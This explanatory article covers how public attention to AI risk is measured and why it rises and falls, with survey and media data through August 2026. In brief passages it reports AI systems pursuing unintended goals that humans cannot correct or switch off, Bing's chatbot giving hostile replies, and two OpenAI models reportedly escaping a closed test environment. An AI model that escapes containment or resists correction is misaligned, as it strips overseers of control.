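# Attention and alarm in public debate about AI risk

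## What public attention to AI risk is and how it is measured

The term "AI risk" covers both harms that people already suffer from artificial intelligence (AI), such as discrimination by automated decision systems, and harms that may never happen, up to the death of all or nearly all humans. Public attention to these risks comes in waves, filling newspapers, searches and social media for some weeks before most people turn to something else. The size of a wave is not a reliable measure of public fear, because the usual measures of attention record several different things, and some of them hardly reflect fear at all.

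### What people fear, and who argues about it

According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues 1,725 AI risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content, loss of privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, harms from how people rely on AI, social and environmental damage such as lost jobs, and failures of the AI systems themselves.

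Extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans, mostly concerns that last domain. The fear is that companies will build systems more capable than people, that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that humans will be unable to correct them or switch them off. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a statement asking the world to treat the danger as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. According to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), the signers included the heads of top US laboratories.

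The main camps differ over which of these harms deserves attention now. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites four narratives that Gilardi and colleagues proposed for AI news, which roughly match the camps. Some researchers and campaigners put extinction risk first, and many of them want to slow or stop the development of the most capable systems. Critics who put present harms first reply that talk of extinction is speculative and draws attention away from people AI is hurting today. A 2023 *Nature* editorial took this side, urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Accelerationists think faster progress will do far more good than harm and see delay as the greater danger. Many people fit none of these groups. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not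 care about both short-term and long-term risks.

### Attention, concern and salience

Attention here means how much people read, search, post and report about a subject in a given period. Concern is how worried they say they are when surveyed about it. Salience is how high the subject ranks among the things they care about, and it is best measured by asking them to name those things without giving them a list. The three often diverge. Someone may read ten articles about AI in a week without becoming more worried, and someone who is very worried about extinction when an interviewer raises it may not think of it again for months.

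In the United States, different measures of attention to AI risk can give very different results. Shen found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles combining AI with the language of risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Yet when the polling company Gallup asked Americans each month from March to September 2026 to name, unprompted, the country's most important problem, its *Most Important Problem* table shows that answers filed under "advancement of computers/technology" never exceeded 1%. The September figure was the same as August's, although by 12 September the Hindustan Times had published *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026). Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, so some answers came too early to reflect that alarm. In September, the pollster Quinnipiac asked Americans directly how concerned they were that future AI systems could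 threaten human survival, and 73% said "somewhat" or "very".

Salience can also fall while concern stays the same. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, gives the example of an economic crisis or a pandemic that takes immigration off voters' minds for a time because it is more pressing, even though nothing about immigration has improved.

### Articles, searches and views

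To count news coverage, researchers choose a set of outlets and a list of words, then use a program to find the articles that contain those words. Shen started with 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles and kept those that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 forms of words for risk or uncertainty, such as "danger", "fear" and "crisis". That left 7,787 articles, about 2%.

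The method's weakness is that it also counts articles in which the two words are unrelated, such as a story about a banking crisis that mentions a chatbot in passing. Shen checked for this by sorting the articles into 18 topics with a statistical model, then reading the 20 most typical articles in each to see whether they discussed a harm from AI. In four topics only 3, 1, 3 and 0 of the 20 did, and Shen discarded those topics. But five relevant articles out of 20 were enough to keep a topic, and the rise to 7.70% is based on every article that matched the keywords, before any topics were discarded. Some of that rise probably occurred because, as AI became part of ordinary business news, more articles that mentioned it also happened to contain the word "risk".

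It is also hard to distinguish between AI risks with a count of this kind. When Shen matched the remaining topics to the seven domains by similarity of wording, the domain of AI system failures received no weight, even though one of the articles under review had "human extinction" in its headline. The "misinformation" series peaked mainly when newspapers covered AI laws and policy, such as the European Union's AI Act. Researchers could not use these series to track attention to extinction risk specifically.

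Totals from different studies are even harder to compare. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) counted 12,385 articles on AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries. Its keywords for finding AI coverage included "virtual reality", "driverless car" and "LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). Shen left out "LLM" because it can also mean a law degree. American sites supplied 64.5% of the articles, and only four sites represented India. A change over time within one count means more than a difference between two counts, if the outlets and keywords stay the same.

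Search data come closer to showing what people do of their own accord. The usual source is Google Trends, a free tool that plots interest in a search term on a scale from 0 to 100. Google takes a sample of searches and divides the number for the term by all searches in the same place and period. It then rescales the results so that the highest point on the graph becomes 100, as the Google News Initiative explains in its course for journalists. The scores are therefore relative to all searches and to the term's own peak.

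Google Trends sets the highest point on each graph to 100 and scales the rest to match, so a later spike can make an earlier one look minor. Suppose that 2 in every million searches concern AI and extinction in a quiet week, and 50 in every million during a scare. The graph shows 4 and 100. If a bigger scare reaches 500 in every million a year later, a new graph shows the same two weeks as 0 and 10. Google also adds random noise to protect users' privacy, which can look like a burst of interest in a rarely searched term. Google warns that Trends is not a scientific poll. A spike means that many people seem to be searching for something, but it doesn't show whether they are frightened or researching an essay.

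Post views produce the largest numbers and need the most caution. In September 2026, an AI researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views on X (formerly Twitter). This is not a count of readers, because one person can add several views. Under the rules in X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post adds a view, wherever the post appears. Seeing it again on a second device adds another, and authors' views of their own posts also count. X's developer documentation defines an impression as one appearance of the post on a user's screen and states that the figure is not unique to each user. A hundred million views could come from ten million people who each had the post on their screens ten times.

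A view count also doesn't measure whether anyone read the post. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who stopped suddenly in the street while scrolling through posts about human extinction. Under X's definition, her views would count the same as those of a user who flicked past the same posts. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out views of posts embedded on other websites and people who hear about a post on television. It is a fair guide to how widely X spread a post, but only weak evidence of how many people took it in.

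### Survey questions, with and without a prompt

Surveys are the main way to measure concern about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys. It also found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion" and "trust" interchangeably, although a person can have a low opinion of a technology and still trust it for a particular task. Almost none of the studies looked at artificial general intelligence, the broadly human-level AI that figures in most extinction scenarios. Much of the concern about AI described in the literature is therefore about more immediate uses, such as facial recognition or medical diagnosis.

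A prompted question names the subject, and the answer choices affect the result. To see how much they matter, Max Roser, the founder of the statistics website Our World in Data, compared five US surveys from 2026 in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026). He used only surveys that drew their respondents at random and left out the many opt-in polls, in which people sign themselves up. Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while a random-sample survey with the same question found 3%.

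All five surveys found more negative than positive views, but by very different margins. The Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited (52%), more excited than concerned (9%), or equally both (37%). Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm (55%) or more good (34%). Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's. A journalist could report that critics of AI outnumber its supporters by almost six to one using Pew's survey, or by about three to two using Quinnipiac's.

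The negative share is nearly the same in both surveys, so most of the difference is in the positive share. Many mildly hopeful people probably choose "equally" when it is offered and "more good" when it is not. Roser's comparison does not prove this, because the two surveys differ in other ways. Quinnipiac telephoned people in March and asked what AI would do, whereas Pew asked an online panel in June how AI made them feel. A clean test would give each version of the question to a random half of one sample.

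Wording also matters for the question about human survival. Roser takes the 73% who were somewhat or very concerned as people who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is reasonable if "a risk" includes a very small one, since people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think very unlikely. The question itself also prompted respondents to think about human survival.

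A poll's publication date can also mislead. Pew published its 52% figure on 16 September 2026, in the middle of that month's alarm, but had finished its interviews on 28 June, so the figure could not reflect the alarm. It was also close to the previous year's result. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put the share at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in June 2025.

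Open questions don't prompt respondents with a topic. Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For its July 2026 survey, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Respondents may give several answers, so the percentages add up to 133. At this sample size, 1% is about a dozen people, and a rise from 1% to 2% could easily be chance. The table also has no separate line for AI, so someone who says that AI is taking people's jobs might well be counted under "unemployment/jobs".

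There is a deeper objection to reading these answers as salience. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that they mix up two things, how important an issue is to a person and how much of a problem it is at the moment. In the simplest version of Wlezien's model, an issue's score for one person is

*score = b × |S − Q|*

where *b* is the weight the person gives the issue, *S* is what the person wants and *Q* is what the person is getting. The person names the issue with the highest score. Take a voter who gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.2. If the economy is 1 unit from what she wants and AI policy is 3 units away, the scores are 0.5 and 0.6, and she names AI. Then prices rise, the economy moves to 2 units away, its score becomes 1.0, and she names the economy. Her view of AI is exactly what it was.

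Something like this may have happened in Gallup's data for 2026. Between February and April, mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% to 8%, while mentions of immigration fell from 20% to 11%. The war may have displaced immigration, or people may have come to see immigration as less of a problem, but the table doesn't show which. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not help much. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two wordings produce strikingly similar answers and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

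Pollsters can instead ask about a series of named issues, as Gallup did before the November 2026 elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. Smaller issues can register in this format, but naming them again prompts respondents to think of them.

### Frames

Counts of articles, searches and views show how much people say about AI but very little about how they present it. To study that, researchers look at frames, which are ways of presenting an issue. The definition goes back to the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that framing means picking out certain parts of reality and making them "more salient" in a text. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* explains that this selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment and a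 remedy. "Salient" here describes how much a detail stands out within a text, not how highly people rank an issue.

In February 2023 Microsoft limited the use of its new Bing chatbot after it had given users bizarre and hostile replies. Here are two invented descriptions of that incident:

> Microsoft's engineers built a system whose behaviour they could neither predict nor explain, and they found out what it would do only after releasing it to the public. Shorter conversations do not solve that problem. Companies should stop building more powerful systems until they know how to control them.

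> Microsoft rushed an unfinished product to market and let its customers find the faults, which are the ordinary result of skipping tests. Regulators should hold it liable, as they would the maker of a defective car.

In both descriptions, the chatbot misbehaved and Microsoft stepped in. The first presents the problem as a machine beyond its makers' control and the remedy as halting development, as someone worried about extinction risk might. The second presents the problem as bad management and the remedy as ordinary product law, as a critic of present harms might. *Method, Mind, and Morality* summarises the work of Johnson and Verdicchio, who object to the first kind of account. They argue that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of the people who build and use a system for autonomy in the machine. A keyword count would record each description as one article, without distinguishing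 between them.

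## Why issues gain and lose attention

Public attention to a problem can rise much faster than the problem gets worse, and often falls long before anyone solves it. In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should put first. Pollution was chosen by 17%, and by 53% in April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, as the magazine Resources reported in *Environment an Enduring Concern*. By 1977 pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems without a list. One theory is that people tire of problems that are costly to solve. Another is that problems compete for limited public attention.

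### Downs's attention cycle

The pollution scare prompted the economist Anthony Downs to describe a pattern that he thought most domestic issues in the United States followed. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called it the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages:

1. Before the public notices, a bad condition exists and some experts or campaigners are already alarmed. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse at this point than later, when the public took an interest.
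2. A dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarms the public. People are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost. It would take a great deal of money, and large groups would have to give something up. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of drivers want to keep driving.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually causing alarm.
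5. The issue settles into a "twilight realm" of less attention and occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the government set up during the alarm usually survive.

Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics and did not measure attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) also notes that he did not make clear whether governments act before or after people realise the cost. If a parliament passes a law during the alarm, an agency will already exist when interest fades, but if people realise the cost first, the alarm may produce no law or agency.

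### Whether AI risk meets Downs's conditions

Downs expected only some issues to follow this course, and he thought those issues generally had three features to some degree: most people do not suffer from the problem, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause it, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. AI risk has all three features in part, but extinction risk does not fit them neatly, because the harm has not happened and could affect everyone.

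When Downs wrote that most people do not suffer, he had in mind problems such as poverty and crime, which affected millions of Americans but usually less than 15% of the population. Everyone else had no daily reminder of them. Some present harms from AI, such as discrimination by automated decision systems, fit this description well. Extinction risk has had no victims so far, so nobody's daily life reminds them of it and journalists have nobody to go back and interview. In Downs's account, attention depends more on what people experience than on what they stand to lose, so attention to extinction risk should fade quickly even though everyone has a personal stake in avoiding it. The forecast would be different if AI put a large part of the population out of work, because those people would think about it every day.

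The condition about who benefits is easier to meet. AI companies and their investors are a powerful minority, and many people who worry about AI also use it. They would lose something if its development slowed, as drivers would if cars were restricted. But it is easier to find someone to blame for AI than for smog, because only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs's theory, argues that racism is hard for a society to confront partly because there is no small group of "villains", whereas people worried about climate change can blame the fossil fuel industry without antagonising most of their neighbours. Anger at AI companies could keep attention going even after people begin to see what they would lose in a slowdown.

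Downs thought a problem had to be dramatic to hold the public's interest, because many people follow the news as entertainment. When television stopped showing riots every night, interest in their causes fell sharply. Human extinction is a dramatic subject, but there is nothing to film. Journalists need an occasion to write about it, such as a resignation or an accident, and afterward the subject becomes an abstract argument again. This suggests that public attention will come in a series of short waves rather than one long one.

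The excitement condition is also the hardest to test. Whenever interest in an issue falls, a defender of the theory can say that the issue must have stopped being exciting. A fair test would have to rate how exciting people find an issue before attention to it falls.

Downs thought that conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed them. If the people who fear extinction from AI are right, that risk instead grows as companies build more capable systems, so the danger could be increasing while attention declines.

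### Competition for limited space

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, explain changes in attention without assuming fixed stages. They treat public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas", such as news media, parliaments and campaign groups. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", which limits how many problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has limited space, a news broadcast has limited time, and a parliamentary committee can hold hearings on only so many days.

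A problem can still grow quickly, because the arenas are connected. A newspaper story leads a politician to ask a question in parliament, and the question gives the newspaper another story. Theories of availability cascades and the social amplification of risk describe this kind of growth in more detail. Limited space, rival problems and the need for fresh drama limit this growth. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the outcome, a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them alive, and most stay at the margins.

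If a war began while newspapers were full of stories about AI and extinction, editors would drop some of those stories to make room for it. Rising prices could displace AI for longer, because people notice them every time they shop.

Pollution also disappeared from lists of the biggest problems in the 1970s. The magazine Resources attributes this partly to the growing importance of other issues, and by 1977 most people were naming the cost of living and unemployment. It adds that answers to open questions tend to follow the news, in which the environment had not been prominent since 1972. Yet when the pollster Louis Harris asked people directly about air pollution, the share who called it "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in late 1976. For water pollution it rose from 40% to 67%. Competition from prices and jobs explains these figures better than the boredom or discouragement of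 Downs's fourth stage, which should have made them fall.

Downs noticed that parts of an old issue may become attached to a new one that dominates public debate, which can help the old issue keep some attention. When prices are the main story, AI campaigners may get more attention by talking about how much electricity data centres use, and in wartime by talking about autonomous weapons. Extinction risk is harder to connect to the price of food. A war or a rise in prices could therefore change which AI risks people hear about, as well as how much they hear about AI.

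Hilgartner and Bosk wrote when newspapers and television controlled most of the space for public debate, and the internet has since added much more. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, which applied their model to blogs, found that blogs offered more room than traditional arenas and gave outsiders a better chance to be heard. But only a few blogs became recognized as places to raise a problem, and bloggers still had to compete for mainstream media coverage. Social media have even more room, but their users' time is still limited, so posts about AI risk compete with everything else on the screen.

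### How fast attention fades

Neither theory specifies how fast attention declines. Cristian Candia and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of the decline in 2019. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (Candia and Uzzi, 2020) restates the model and applies it to patents and physics papers. The model divides attention into a part that fades quickly, sustained by conversation, and a part that fades slowly, sustained by records such as articles, books and memorials. After the September 11 attacks, for example, New Yorkers first talked with close friends about what had happened, and newspaper articles, books and official ceremonies later reminded them of it.

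All the attention starts in conversation. Some of it disappears and some passes into records, where it fades in turn. Adding the two parts together gives

*S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + re^(−qt)]*

where

- *S(t)* is the attention that remains at time *t*, counted from the start of the decline
- *N* is the attention at the start, when *t* = 0
- *p* is the rate at which attention sustained by conversation disappears
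- *r* is the rate at which attention passes from conversation into records
- *q* is the rate at which attention sustained by records disappears
- *e* is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Suppose that attention starts at *N* = 100 and that, per day, *p* = 0.30, *r* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.002. These values are illustrative and are not fitted to data about AI. After a week about 16 remains, almost 11 of it from conversation and the rest from records. Records become the larger source on the ninth day. After 60 days about 6 remains, practically all from records, and after a year about 3.

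The share of attention that passes into records is *r/(p + r)*, about 6% here. Doubling *r* to 0.04 raises what is left after a week only from 16 to 20, but it nearly doubles what is left after 60 days, from about 6 to between 10 and 11. If the model is right, what people write down or set up during a wave of attention to AI strongly affects how much attention remains two months later.

The 2019 study fitted the model to songs, films, biographies, papers and patents over periods of years, so it does not show that news fades this way from day to day. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022) studied the shorter period in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, using daily views of English Wikipedia pages about the deaths of 8,684 well-known people and 237 earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. In all five categories, the quickly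 fading part of the attention shrank by about a third each day (a decay rate of about 0.4 a day). The slowly fading part became the larger of the two 10 or 11 days after the peak.

Their own equation differs in the slow part, where the decline becomes more gradual over time. It usually fitted the views slightly better than Candia's. For terrorist attacks, it typically explained 76% of the variation, compared with 75% for Candia's. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) found a similar pattern in mentions of 2,362 people after their deaths. A burst of mentions faded until it was smaller than a constant background, after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. The agreement between the studies is good evidence that most attention to a single event fades within about two weeks.

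The study by Igarashi and colleagues is weaker evidence about attention to AI risk. A death or an earthquake happens once, whereas AI companies keep releasing new systems and people keep arguing about them. The study also left out every event whose page views peaked five or more days after it happened, which would exclude a controversy that took a week to build up.

### What tests of the cycle found

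The largest test of Downs's cycle discussed here measured government attention rather than public attention. Peters and Hogwood recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Such changes usually require a law or an explicit decision, so Peters and Hogwood took them as a sign that politicians were paying attention to a subject. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For environmental organisations, 67% of the changes came in the 1970s and the other 33% in the 1960s. The peaks tended to come when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

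This supports the idea that political attention rises and falls, but it is weak evidence for or against Downs's five stages, because a decade is too long a period to show alarm turning into regret over costs. Some areas also departed from the pattern. Natural resources peaked twice, with 26% of its changes in the 1930s, 8% in the 1950s and 29% in the 1970s. Housing peaked in the 1940s mainly because the government was replacing organisations it had created in the 1930s, not because the public had just discovered a housing problem.

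Other issues never reach the stage of alarm. Nisbet and Huge (2006) studied 25 years of articles about genetically modified crops and other plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The subject remained less controversial in the United States than in the rest of the world. The technology was much the same everywhere, so its features cannot fully explain how much alarm it caused. Nisbet and Huge point to the political and media environment, including which type of journalist covers a subject and how much space it gets on opinion pages. A technology covered only by science reporters may never cause public alarm.

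Disease outbreaks come closer to Downs's sequence. According to *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, earlier research found that coverage jumps when an outbreak begins and then emphasizes its severity more as the consequences accumulate. Outbreaks usually end, but with a lasting problem, new events can restart the cycle or keep it from finishing. In *Environmentalism Isn't a Fad, but a Bedrock Story* (Los Angeles Times, 1995), the environmental scientist Donella Meadows complained that journalists exaggerate a problem, turn against the people who warned of it and then drop the subject until they find something new. She had seen this happen twice with the environment, and thought a series of events had kept the first round going for almost a decade after 1970.

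Repeated events can also raise the level to which attention falls. If an equally large event happens every 60 days in the example with *N* = 100, attention is at about 6 just before the second event, about 11 before the third and about 15 before the fourth, because the slowly fading attention left over from each event adds up. This assumes that people react to the fourth event as strongly as to the first. If they get bored, as Downs expected, the level will rise more slowly or not at all.

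### Whether attention settles at a higher level

Downs thought that problems which had been through the cycle almost always got more attention afterwards than problems the public had not yet discovered. One reason is that alarm can create institutions whose staff keep working on a problem after most people have lost interest. Green-Pedersen and Wolfe (2010) describe how a surge of attention can create enthusiasm and then a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement in which a small set of institutions controls an issue.

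Peters and Hogwood tested this idea with their federal data. In the five policy areas they compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure is less solid than it looks, because their "1930s" begin in March 1933 and their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which leaves more time for changes to occur in the later period. Counted per year from the same data, changes in welfare organisations rose from about 1.0 before the peak decade to 2.0 after it, but changes in transportation fell from 2.2 to 1.8. Education, another of the five, was busiest in the last period, so there was no later period to compare. Housing, which they left out of the comparison, fell from 2.3 to 1.5. Defence and international affairs rose. Higher activity after a peak seems to be common, but Downs's "almost always" is too strong.

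Search data also count against a permanent rise in attention. Slate Star Codex's *What Happened To 90s Environmentalism?* (2019) reported that Google searches for "rainforests" had fallen to about 18% of their 2004 level, for "endangered species" to 25% and for "pollution" to 43%. These scores are relative to all Google searches, so part of the fall may reflect people using Google for many more things. The figures also start in 2004, long after the first wave of environmental alarm, so they cannot show whether interest was still higher than before that wave. They do fit the slow decline in Candia's model, in which even the attention sustained by records eventually runs out.

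Coverage of AI has clearly risen, as several studies cited in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found, but ordinary business news probably accounts for part of the increase. To find out whether attention to a risk such as extinction stays higher after a wave of alarm, researchers could measure the share of AI articles that discuss that risk in the quiet months before and after each wave.

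## Waves of attention to AI risk from 2014 to August 2026

Since 2014, public warnings that AI could cause human extinction have repeatedly made headlines. General news coverage of AI has grown over the same period, apart from a dip in the early 2020s. Most counts measure this general coverage, so they show when AI was in the news more clearly than when people were paying attention to extinction risk.

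### Hawking, Bostrom and Musk, 2014–15

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". The release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, prompted the article. The same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines smarter than people, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

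These warnings came from famous people but drew little attention. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the Nexis news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found just over 2,000 in English since 2005, with the number rising noticeably only from about 2017. The search would have missed some articles that used other terms, such as Musk's "existential threat". But The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* also found that AI was practically absent through 2015 from articles containing the word "apocalypse".

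The tone at the time was generally hopeful. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), crowd workers rated 30 years of *New York Times* articles about AI, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

The warnings had more effect on the AI industry than on the news. In December 2015 Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced $1 billion for OpenAI, a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start it. The study suggests that a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can lose the call for regulation as it spreads, leaving a claim that excites investors. Seven years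 later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the next wave of attention.

### A peak in 2019 and a dip before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. The number was minimal until 2015, peaked in 2019 and then fell, with some fluctuations, until ChatGPT appeared.

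Three graduate students coded all 208 articles that these papers ran during the dip, between July 2021 and June 2022, with AI as the central topic. Of these, 46% presented AI's benefits as outweighing its costs, and 37% presented the costs as outweighing the benefits. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises about it, although most articles contained neither.

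The tone varied with the newspaper and the people it quoted. Benefits dominated in 58% of *Wall Street Journal* articles but only 29% of *Washington Post* articles. Articles were mainly positive in 71% of cases where everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% where nobody quoted had a stake. This matters because companies supply much of the news about AI. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of AI articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements.

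### The 2023 wave

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular, free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller.

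The best-known warnings came after this growth had begun. In March 2023, more than 1,000 academics, politicians and technology figures called for a six-month pause in training certain AI systems. At the start of May, newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google and was warning of existential risk. The statement comparing extinction risk to pandemics and nuclear war followed on 30 May. In June, *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover (Freethink, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*). The same month, an adviser to British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. Sunak was by then planning an international summit, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic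 harm.

In 2023, for the first time, more articles about the apocalypse touched on AI than on nuclear weapons, according to The Conversation. This gives some idea of how much attention extinction risk in particular received.

Danger also became more prominent in the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected. They used software that labels the kind of situation a phrase describes, such as a warning or somebody being at risk. After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles with at least one danger phrase in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to 377. Had the share stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have risen to about 317, so roughly four-fifths of the increase came from growth in AI coverage.

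Part of the rise from 37.7% to 44.8% may also be because articles mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average instead of 8.8, so each had more chances to include a danger phrase. But danger phrases also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of everything the software labelled, and that share does not depend on how often an article mentions AI.

Ryazanov and colleagues found a larger change when they had two people independently code 200 sentences with danger phrases from each period. The share in which AI itself was the source of danger rose from 35% to 64% according to one coder, and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other. Much of this increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28% or 30.5% of the sentences, depending on the coder. By contrast, a study of five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, cited in *Landscape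 of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), found that they discussed AI's risks less often than its benefits but in more specific terms.

### Whether 2024 and early 2025 were quiet

Techdirt's *2024*, which is critical of the alarm, makes the clearest statement that attention fell after 2023. It said that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down", and named two laws as cautionary tales: the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a California safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. This is a judgement about the debate and the backlash to it, not based on a count of articles.

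Other evidence points the other way. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI with a post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of companies' annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. But annual reports appear months after the events they describe, so the rise may be a delayed reaction to ChatGPT. Companies also write these reports mainly for investors, so the rise is not evidence that the public was paying more attention.

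Extinction risk returned to public debate in the autumn of 2025. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In October, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. It is hard to say how large this revival was, because Shen's *Wall Street Journal* count gives only one figure for the whole of 2025 and so doesn't show changes within the year.

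### January to August 2026

In February 2026 an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" went viral. The same month, Mrinank Sharma resigned from the safeguards team at the AI company Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma's post reached about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. Leike's post had drawn more views, 6.1 million, in the supposedly quiet year of 2024, although that may have taken longer than two days.

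Americans were also turning against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Lichtenberg reports that in three separate trackers, opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. People were largely angry about matters such as electricity bills, and could join a protest without having thought about extinction.

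In July an open letter urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a closed test environment. The number of signatures is a measure of concern inside the companies, not of public attention. Respondents to Gallup's monthly surveys still rarely mentioned technology.

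### Which risks the news covers

Extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI's dangers. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that described a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

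| Risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, bias, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
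| Environmental | Carbon emissions, energy and water use | 1.9% |

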